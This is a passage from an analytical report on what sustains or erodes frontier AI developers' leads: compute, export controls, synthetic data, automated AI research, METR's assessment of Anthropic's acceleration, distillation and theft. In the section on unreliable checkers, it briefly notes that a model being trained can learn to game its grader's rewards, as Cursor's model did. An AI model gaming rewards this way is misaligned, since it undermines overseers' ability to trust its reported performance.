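- **One model.** The website's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 operations, about 5,000 times Llama 2's compute. If the true number were ten times lower, compute would account for 2.1 of the improvement instead of 2.9. GPT-4.5 would also look much less inefficient, with the individual-model term shrinking from −1.3 to −0.5.
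- **All of one developer's models.** If the estimates were ten times too high for every model, the developer effect would absorb the error and hide a tenfold advantage in efficiency.
- **Errors that grow over time.** If outsiders overestimated each generation by more than the last, the regression would count better algorithms as more compute.

Only 16 of the 809 models depend on the website's estimates, so the general relationship between compute and scores is fairly reliable. The claim about the frontier is less reliable, but Kaplan's disclosure concerns Anthropic's models, and we don't know whether outsiders were as wrong about OpenAI's.

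Much of the disagreement comes from studying different models. Mertens and colleagues leave out reasoning models because they lack data on how much compute those models use to answer. They report that including ten of them makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

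Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The company's spending on compute roughly tripled in 2025 and was set to triple again in 2026, so a sudden surge in chips is unlikely to explain the acceleration. Better methods probably account for much of it.

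But developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but if research compute matters at all, a developer with more chips can use them to find better algorithms and take the lead that way. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

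Some methods also work only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A developer limited to small runs would gain almost nothing from it, even with full instructions. Engineers also have to work hard to keep chips busy as they get faster, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that outsiders see the result simply as growth in compute.

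The size of the largest training run is therefore a poor guide to who will lead. Anthropic entered 2026 with fewer chips than OpenAI and held the capability record by November. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their data. Total compute for experiments probably matters more, and a company can buy it with revenue or outside capital.

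### When a compute lead stops mattering

A leader may keep outspending a follower and still lose its advantage on some measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer, which invests more in compute each year, with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better algorithms and cheaper computation. If effective compute grows by a factor of b a year for the first and a smaller factor a for the second, the performance gap after t years is

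P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

where C₀ is their starting compute and P turns compute into performance. If P has an upper limit, as a test scored out of 100 does, the gap eventually closes, because both developers approach the same limit. If P has no limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. A measure that rises in line with log C, as general capability indices roughly do, widens the gap by the same amount every year.

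Suppose shared progress multiplies both developers' effective compute by four each year, and the leader also quadruples its spending. Both start with an error rate of 10%. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute, which gives these results:

| Year | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference in points | Tasks per error, follower / leader |
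|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10 / 10 |
| 3 | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.5 | 19 / 36 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.14% | 1.0 | 85 / 716 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.002% | 0.14 | 716 / 51,000 |

After 20 years, both models score almost perfectly on the test and the gap in percentage points has nearly vanished, but the follower's time lag has grown to ten years. The two models are nearly interchangeable for someone who checks their work every few hours, but the leader's model is about 70 times better for someone who wants to leave it alone for as long as possible.

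The divergence depends on the leader's spending growing faster than the follower's indefinitely. If the leader instead always has ten times as much compute as the follower, it makes about 30% fewer errors and its time lead stays at about 20 months rather than growing. The model also assumes that the follower gets all the shared progress, which is less likely if leaders keep their best methods secret.

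Safety can also look different on the two kinds of measure. The share of tests on which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100%, and it can fall while expected harm rises. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times as much harm, expected harm rises by 50%.

### Chip supply and export controls

A follower with plenty of money still needs to find chips to buy. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used by the two largest independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, has been growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and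 a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

For now, the leaders can outbid poorer developers, and chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% by May 2026. This can't last long, because once the leaders hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require investment to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

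Export controls directly limit which chips a developer can buy, however much money it has. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, changing the limits several times. A Chinese developer can use revenue or state backing to get around a ban only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or building its own. In the gap equation, the controls are a steady push like φ, because a Chinese company would face the same restrictions even if it had the world's best model.

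The five developers with the most compute, according to Epoch AI, are all American. The smallest of them, xAI, had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so any single Chinese developer probably had well under half of OpenAI's 1.7 million. The gap in capability is much narrower. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about four months behind the record in July 2026.

Scarcity may have forced Chinese developers to become more efficient, but the evidence is mixed. In data from Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient as the minor developers, the lowest figure for any major developer, while 01.AI, also Chinese, is more than 20 times as efficient as the minor developers. The data leave out R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous.

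A simpler explanation is that one strong training run doesn't need a large share of the world's chips. If 29,000 H100s can produce a frontier model in 100 days, chip controls would have to be extremely tight to prevent such a run. They restrict the thousands of experiments before the run and the serving of customers afterwards more than the run itself. A developer short of chips can publish its model's weights and let users supply the hardware, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, but it gives up much of the revenue that would have paid for its next chips.

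Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed limit on compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied. Controls that hold a country's chip supply constant can therefore delay a given capability without preventing it. To preserve a lead, controls must keep the follower's supply growing more slowly than the leader's.

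## Synthetic data and automated AI research

Developers also use their chips to run the models they already have. These models can write training data for their successors and do some of the research needed to build them. Both feedback loops depend on how good the current model is, not on customers or investors, so they are the most likely source of a self-reinforcing lead.

### How a model makes training material

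Synthetic data is training data that models produce, usually filtered by some check of correctness. In the simplest method, the developer gives a model a large set of problems and has it attempt each one many times. A checker then evaluates the attempts, for example by comparing a final answer with a known one, running tests on software, or verifying each step of a mathematical proof. The developer discards the failures and trains the next model on the rest.

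This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and its successor can learn from that solution. A weaker model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts needs about ten times as many for the same chance. A developer with a better model can therefore produce data on harder problems, or use less compute on the same ones.

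Practice environments extend the method to longer tasks. A typical one is a copy of a software project with a bug in it, where the model can run commands, see the results and try again. Developers use these environments for reinforcement learning.

A large model can also teach a smaller one. According to its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct worked solutions from its own reasoning model and trained smaller models on them, along with 200,000 other examples. A 32-billion-parameter model taught this way scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning and 79.8% for R1 itself. Teaching therefore lets a leader make cheaper versions of what it already has, and it can help a follower catch up if the follower obtains a leader's outputs.

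### Where no reliable check exists

Code and mathematics suit these methods best. Even there, the checker has to be extremely accurate on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves a share p of its attempts, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + 0.01(1 − p))

If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, 99% of the accepted answers are correct for a problem the model solves half the time, but only about half are correct for a problem it solves 1% of the time. A small flaw in the checker therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, where new data would be most valuable. Formal proof checkers almost never accept a wrong proof, but software tests can miss serious errors.

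No program can check whether an essay is insightful or a research direction is promising. Developers can use another model to grade such work, but the model in training may learn how to get high grades instead of how to do the work well, much as Cursor's model learned to game its rewards. Other checks, such as clinical trials of a drug, are reliable but too slow to repeat as many times as training requires.

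There is some evidence that progress has been faster where developers have concentrated this kind of training. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models and found none in the measure built from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

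Work done after pretraining seems to account for about half of recent progress in open-weight models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. That share includes both better training and more compute spent on each answer, and Ivanov isn't sure it carries over to the leading closed models.

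### Model collapse

In 2024, many people expected synthetic data to ruin the models that learned from it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature* that July. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation, and rare material disappeared first.

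A bell curve shows why. If you take 100 random draws from one, fit a new curve to them by the standard method, and repeat this with each new curve, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per round because each sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original.

But Shumailov and colleagues replaced most or all of the old data in every round, which no developer has a reason to do. When they kept 10% of the original text, quality fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each generation's synthetic data is added to all the earlier data, including the real data. In the paper's linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value (π²/6) if the data accumulates.

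Later work suggests that the right mixture can do better than real data alone. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Textbook-style material a model wrote from scratch did worse, and some of those results resembled collapse. The study covers only one round of training on synthetic data, so it can't rule out damage that builds up over several rounds.

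Kang and colleagues also found that larger models don't necessarily write better pretraining data than a model with about 8 billion parameters. If so, a leader that rephrases web text gains very little that a follower couldn't produce itself. A strong model is more likely to give its developer an advantage by solving hard problems, when those solutions are then checked. These studies of collapse don't test training on checked solutions, where the checker adds information that the model didn't have.

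### When research speeds itself up

Automated AI research is a broader loop, since a model that can do research may improve any part of the process. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) analyses this loop using a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

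Write S for software efficiency and R for cumulative research effort, so that S = Rʳ. Each doubling of S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), because the easy ideas go first. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that research effort per year is proportional to S. After one doubling, the next one needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort, but the researchers work twice as fast. It therefore takes

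2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The difference builds up quickly:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. A 2025 follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for frontier AI, with a median of 1.2. The range is wide because nobody has a good record of how much effort went into past improvements. The value of r could fall as software approaches whatever limit exists.

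### Whether experiments and people hold it back

The main objection is that researchers need compute as well as ideas. If labour multiplies but the number of chips stays fixed, research effort grows more slowly than S. In Tadepalli's model, for instance, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so doubling S would raise effort by only 46%. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 that comes to 1.22, so progress slows down. It would speed up only if r were above 1.8.

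One reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps with small experiments, but it helps less if an idea has to be tested at the scale of the largest models, because those models are growing too. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether labour can substitute for compute. In their basic model, it could. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The data are too limited to show which version is right.

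People can be a bottleneck too. In a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, one commenter considers researchers who spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up. Coding ten times faster would raise their output by a factor of only 1.8, and even instant coding would at most double it.

That ceiling rises as AI takes over more kinds of work, and full automation isn't necessary for a large speedup. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises Anthropic for overlooking this. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even with people choosing the overall direction.

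### Faster progress with the same time lead

If research does speed itself up, the same lead in time becomes a larger capability gap, but the lead in time doesn't necessarily grow. If two developers follow the same path three months apart, the gap between them is 3.5 index points when progress is 14 points a year, and 7 points when it is 28.

Once the follower's own models are good enough, it gets the same help from AI as the leader did. The leader progresses faster at any given moment because it is further along an accelerating path. In the gap equation, λ is positive, so the capability gap reinforces itself while the time lead stays constant.

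For the time lead to grow, the follower has to pass through each level more slowly than the leader did. If v_L and v_F are the leader's and follower's speeds at the same level of capability, then

change in time lead per index point = 1/v_F − 1/v_L

Suppose the leader gained 14 points at a rate of 28 a year, and the follower later gains the same 14 points at 20 a year. The leader took 6 months and the follower takes 8.4, so a three-month lead grows to 5.4 months.

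A follower might be slower because it has fewer chips for experiments, or because the leader keeps its best methods secret. Or it might be faster, because it knows what is possible, can hire people who have done the work before, and buys its chips later and more cheaply. Automation could widen a time lead if it increases the returns to having more chips. Otherwise, whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on these other differences.

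A constant time lead can still become very important, as in Forethought's example of two economies 14 years apart. With a three-month lead, a developer's software is 1.4 times as efficient as its follower's if efficiency doubles every six months, and 8 times as efficient if it doubles every month. Whether that advantage is decisive depends on what the developer can do with it in three months.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

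Several measurements from late 2026 suggest that progress has sped up. The most dramatic is in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the log-perplexity of the company's models, although Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it would show competitors where OpenAI stands. Log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gives to the word fragment that actually comes next.

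*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability p rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

Cotra and Denain at METR based their sevenfold figure on 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the multiple ranges from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

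The steep fall may have a more ordinary cause than AI-assisted research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The fall would then reflect a backlog of human work that was finished at about the same time, followed by larger training runs that had needed the same fixes. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but treats it as the default explanation.

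Averaging over the delay makes the acceleration look much smaller. If the model at 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, loss has fallen by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4. That is a little over 0.04 a year, about twice the slow rate rather than seven times. If a backlog explains the acceleration, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used it up, whereas AI-driven research should keep it going.

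Anthropic's figures somewhat support gw's explanation. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different text, so we can't compare their loss levels.

Measurement problems may also have exaggerated the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into fragments. Larger fragments are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

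The general capability indices from Epoch AI and METR show no matching break. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation from METR researchers, who think that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Gains in that skill raise benchmark scores without lowering pretraining loss, as with OpenAI's o3. Kaplan reports similar gains from reinforcement learning at Anthropic. OpenAI's loss curve is therefore good evidence of a sudden improvement in pretraining, but much weaker evidence that overall AI progress has become seven times faster.

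### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the acceleration from inside a company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

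The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with the earlier trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the results:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
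| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

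METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By a simple proportional split of the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but it has no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AI still couldn't by itself make major contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described signs that this might change soon.

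Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a conclusion that is particularly hard to assess because of these omissions.

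If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, though she didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total pace. Labour is only one input to better methods. If it matters about as much as compute for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up faster. Cotra therefore suggests that a tenfold speedup in labour may be necessary by now, though she stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

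The required tenfold speedup is demanding because, by the same arithmetic as in the coding example, no more than a tenth of the original work can still run at human speed. Cotra notes that a speedup of this size fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimated their own at about twelvefold. Those reports came from quick polls on the company's internal chat, and METR gave them little weight. METR had said in its earlier review that its own randomised trials made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

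The assessment also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a doubling of the pace due to AI as a warning threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

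### One jump or a compounding loop

If AI research speeds itself up with r above 1, the pace should keep rising. A single change from one steady pace to a faster one would look much the same at first. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with one jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, progress still accelerated, but by less than METR's headline figure.

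Internal models make it harder to explain the whole change as a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that explanation would be possible with the public models alone, but that the internal ones rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But these models cover a short period, and a few points at the end of a series aren't enough to reliably distinguish a curve from a steeper straight line.

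Another objection is that automated research may not have caused Anthropic's recent speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the frontier's speedup in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, which then led for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled, so each company has sped up once, by a similar amount. Nobody credits automated research with the first speedup, because the models of 2024 weren't good enough to help much. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

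Part of this is compatible with METR's judgement that non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. But it conflicts with METR's view that AI explains most of the present acceleration, the reasons for which are redacted.

In Nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up first and took the lead, and Anthropic sped up later and passed it. The lead seems to have depended on which developer had most recently made similar improvements, rather than on an advantage that goes to whoever is already ahead. But AI could do little research for most of that period, so this record is better evidence about the loops that existed then than about the one METR thinks has begun.

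Anthropic evidently thinks secrecy matters here, since it described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If it is right, withholding that information helps to preserve the time lead.

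## How rivals catch up, and how long frontier leads have lasted

A leader that keeps its methods secret blocks only one of the ways followers can catch up. Followers can still hire the leader's staff, benefit from cheaper computing, build on models that others give away, train on the leader's outputs or steal its model.

These channels shrink a lead only if they help the follower more than the leader. If everyone adopts a method that makes training three times as efficient, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still gets a tenth of the benefit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to developers in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

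### Methods, staff and cheaper computing

A follower that reads about a new method can skip the failed experiments behind it. Even an announcement without technical details helps, because it shows that the result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1.

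The leader can publish less, but it can't hide that its product works. Copying still takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months for a training run, and at its recent pace the frontier would move 3.5 points in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research. Leaders also read what followers publish.

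Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which ideas failed. Leading labs can offer higher pay to keep them. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff therefore move to the richest labs as well as away from them, and Epoch AI doubts that followers gain much overall. Moves among the leading companies probably do more to keep those companies level with one another than moves to followers do to help them catch up. Leaders can also protect their knowledge by limiting what each employee knows, but this makes it harder for their researchers to work together.

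Cheaper chips and better algorithms help everyone. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a follower that reaches the leader's present level in six months can provide it for 28% of today's cost (1/√13). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

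The leader can't stop costs from falling, and it gets the same savings as its rivals. Falling costs let a poorer developer afford any fixed level of capability, but they don't bring that developer closer to a frontier that keeps moving. They do limit how long the leader can charge a high price for any one level of capability.

Open-weight releases let a developer skip pretraining and start from somebody else's model, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi. Leaders rarely publish the weights of their best models, so these releases mostly help other developers catch up to the best open model, though leaders can study them too. Whether companies release weights depends on their business strategy, which changes often. Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek's success, while Meta, once a prominent advocate of openness, has moved towards closed models and says it will eventually offer open versions.

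### Distillation and theft

Distillation, or training on the leader's outputs, seems to help followers most. Epoch AI's rough guess is that it lets a follower get several times as much out of its compute, which would narrow but not close a tenfold compute gap.

Distillation appears to save much more compute on some tasks than on others. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training.

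The data needed for distillation is cheap. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $160,000 and 100 billion would cost $4 million. These costs do very little to deter a serious competitor, given that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

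Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. In competition mathematics, R1's 32-billion-parameter student came fairly close to R1, but the 7-billion-parameter student scored only 55.5% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work. A model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so the follower still needs practice environments and chips for reinforcement learning.

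Leaders try to detect and block large-scale harvesting of their models' outputs. OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it works. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, 100,000 prompts would yield only a quarter of the data used to distil R1.

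These defences can affect honest customers. Anthropic doesn't disclose how Claude Fable's safeguard against distillation works, because doing so would help people get round it. The software engineer Addy Osmani complains that users can get more cautious treatment without being told.

A follower would gain more from stealing a model's weights than from distilling the model, and keeping the model off the market doesn't protect it from theft. The thief could run the model without paying the leader, remove its safeguards and use it for research that the leader's terms forbid. But the thief would still lack the leader's chips and staff, and at the current pace the stolen model would be well behind the frontier within a year. The leader can limit who has access to the weights and how fast data can leave its servers, though this makes its own researchers' work somewhat harder.

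### Building the next model with the leader's own

Parker Whitfill, who worked with Cheryl Wu on whether research labour can replace compute, has questioned the idea that self-improving AI would secure a leader's position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it could lock in America's lead over China. Whitfill's argument runs as follows:

1. A leader uses model A to build model B, and B to build model C.
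2. It puts C on sale.
3. A follower buys access to C and uses it to build model D.
4. The follower didn't pay to develop B or C, so it reaches D having spent far less, and may now be ahead.

The saving in the fourth step is smaller than it may seem if each model costs more than the last. Suppose the four models cost 1, 3, 9 and 27. The leader spends 40 to reach D and the follower spends 27, so skipping three generations saves the follower only about a third of what the leader spent. The follower also needs enough chips to train D and run the experiments behind it.

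The third step alone doesn't put the follower in front either. The leader has C before its customers do, and can start on D while it tests C and prepares it for sale. If the two companies are otherwise equal, the follower finishes later by the length of that delay. To overtake the leader, it needs another advantage, such as more compute or a better idea.

But the argument matters even if the follower never overtakes the leader. If both companies can use the same AI models as researchers, better AI speeds up the follower's research as well as the leader's. Any growth in the leader's time lead must then come from chips or secret methods. This undermines the simplest story of a self-reinforcing lead, in which the company with the best model also has the best researchers.

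The leader can forbid customers to use C to build competing models, but Whitfill doubts that it could enforce such a ban, legally or technically. Collecting billions of tokens for distillation may produce unusual traffic, but a rival's engineer who asks for help with training code looks much like any other programmer. The rival could also buy access through another company.

A leader might instead sell a weaker version. Anthropic already sells one underlying model in two forms. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. These safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, but a developer could restrict help with AI research in a similar way. However, AI research consists largely of coding and long technical tasks, which are also what business customers pay most for. The leader could avoid this problem by selling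 narrow tools or finished products, such as a drug its AI has designed, but it would have to build a business around each one.

The most secure option is to keep the best model inside the company. Competitors then can't buy it or learn from its outputs, though they might still steal it or hire people who know how it works.

### What secrecy costs the leader

A leader that withholds its best model gives up some revenue. Anthropic's sales cover nearly all its operating costs, so it couldn't stop selling models altogether without finding tens of billions of dollars a year elsewhere. It could sell an older model instead, and the revenue it lost would depend on the size of its lead.

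A company five points ahead of its nearest rival can keep its newer models secret, sell one that is four months old, and still match the rival's. It loses only the premium that customers would have paid for a better model. A company one point ahead would fall behind in the market after holding back its newer models for less than a month. Secrecy therefore costs a company least when its lead is large, which makes large leads easier to preserve.

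Some customers would hardly notice if the leader withheld its best model. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. A company that relies on a model for day-long coding tasks would probably care much more. Withholding the model also leaves the leader more chips for research, because it doesn't need them to serve the model to customers.

The leader also gives up user data that would show how the new model fails in ordinary work, although its own staff can supply some of it. The lost revenue probably matters more, since extra usage data seems to have diminishing returns.

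### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the clearest lead of the period. That September, Korinek and Vipra wrote that it was significantly ahead of every other model. In March 2024, Anthropic briefly took first place in a popular ranking based on users' choices between two models' answers.

In *Neural Network Effects*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek counted 14 companies that had passed the original GPT-4 by October 2024. The underlying paper, published in November, puts the number at 16. By then the original GPT-4 was a year and a half old and no longer OpenAI's latest model. By the ranking's formula, OpenAI's best model in November 2024 would beat the original GPT-4 in 71% of comparisons, but Google's best model in only 55% and Anthropic's in 58%.

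Later leads were mostly shorter. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, OpenAI's first reasoning models led from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 retook the lead 16 days later. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. ProPakistani reports that this was Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

Some of these changes are too small to be sure of. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index. By May 2026, Epoch had refitted the index, and GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

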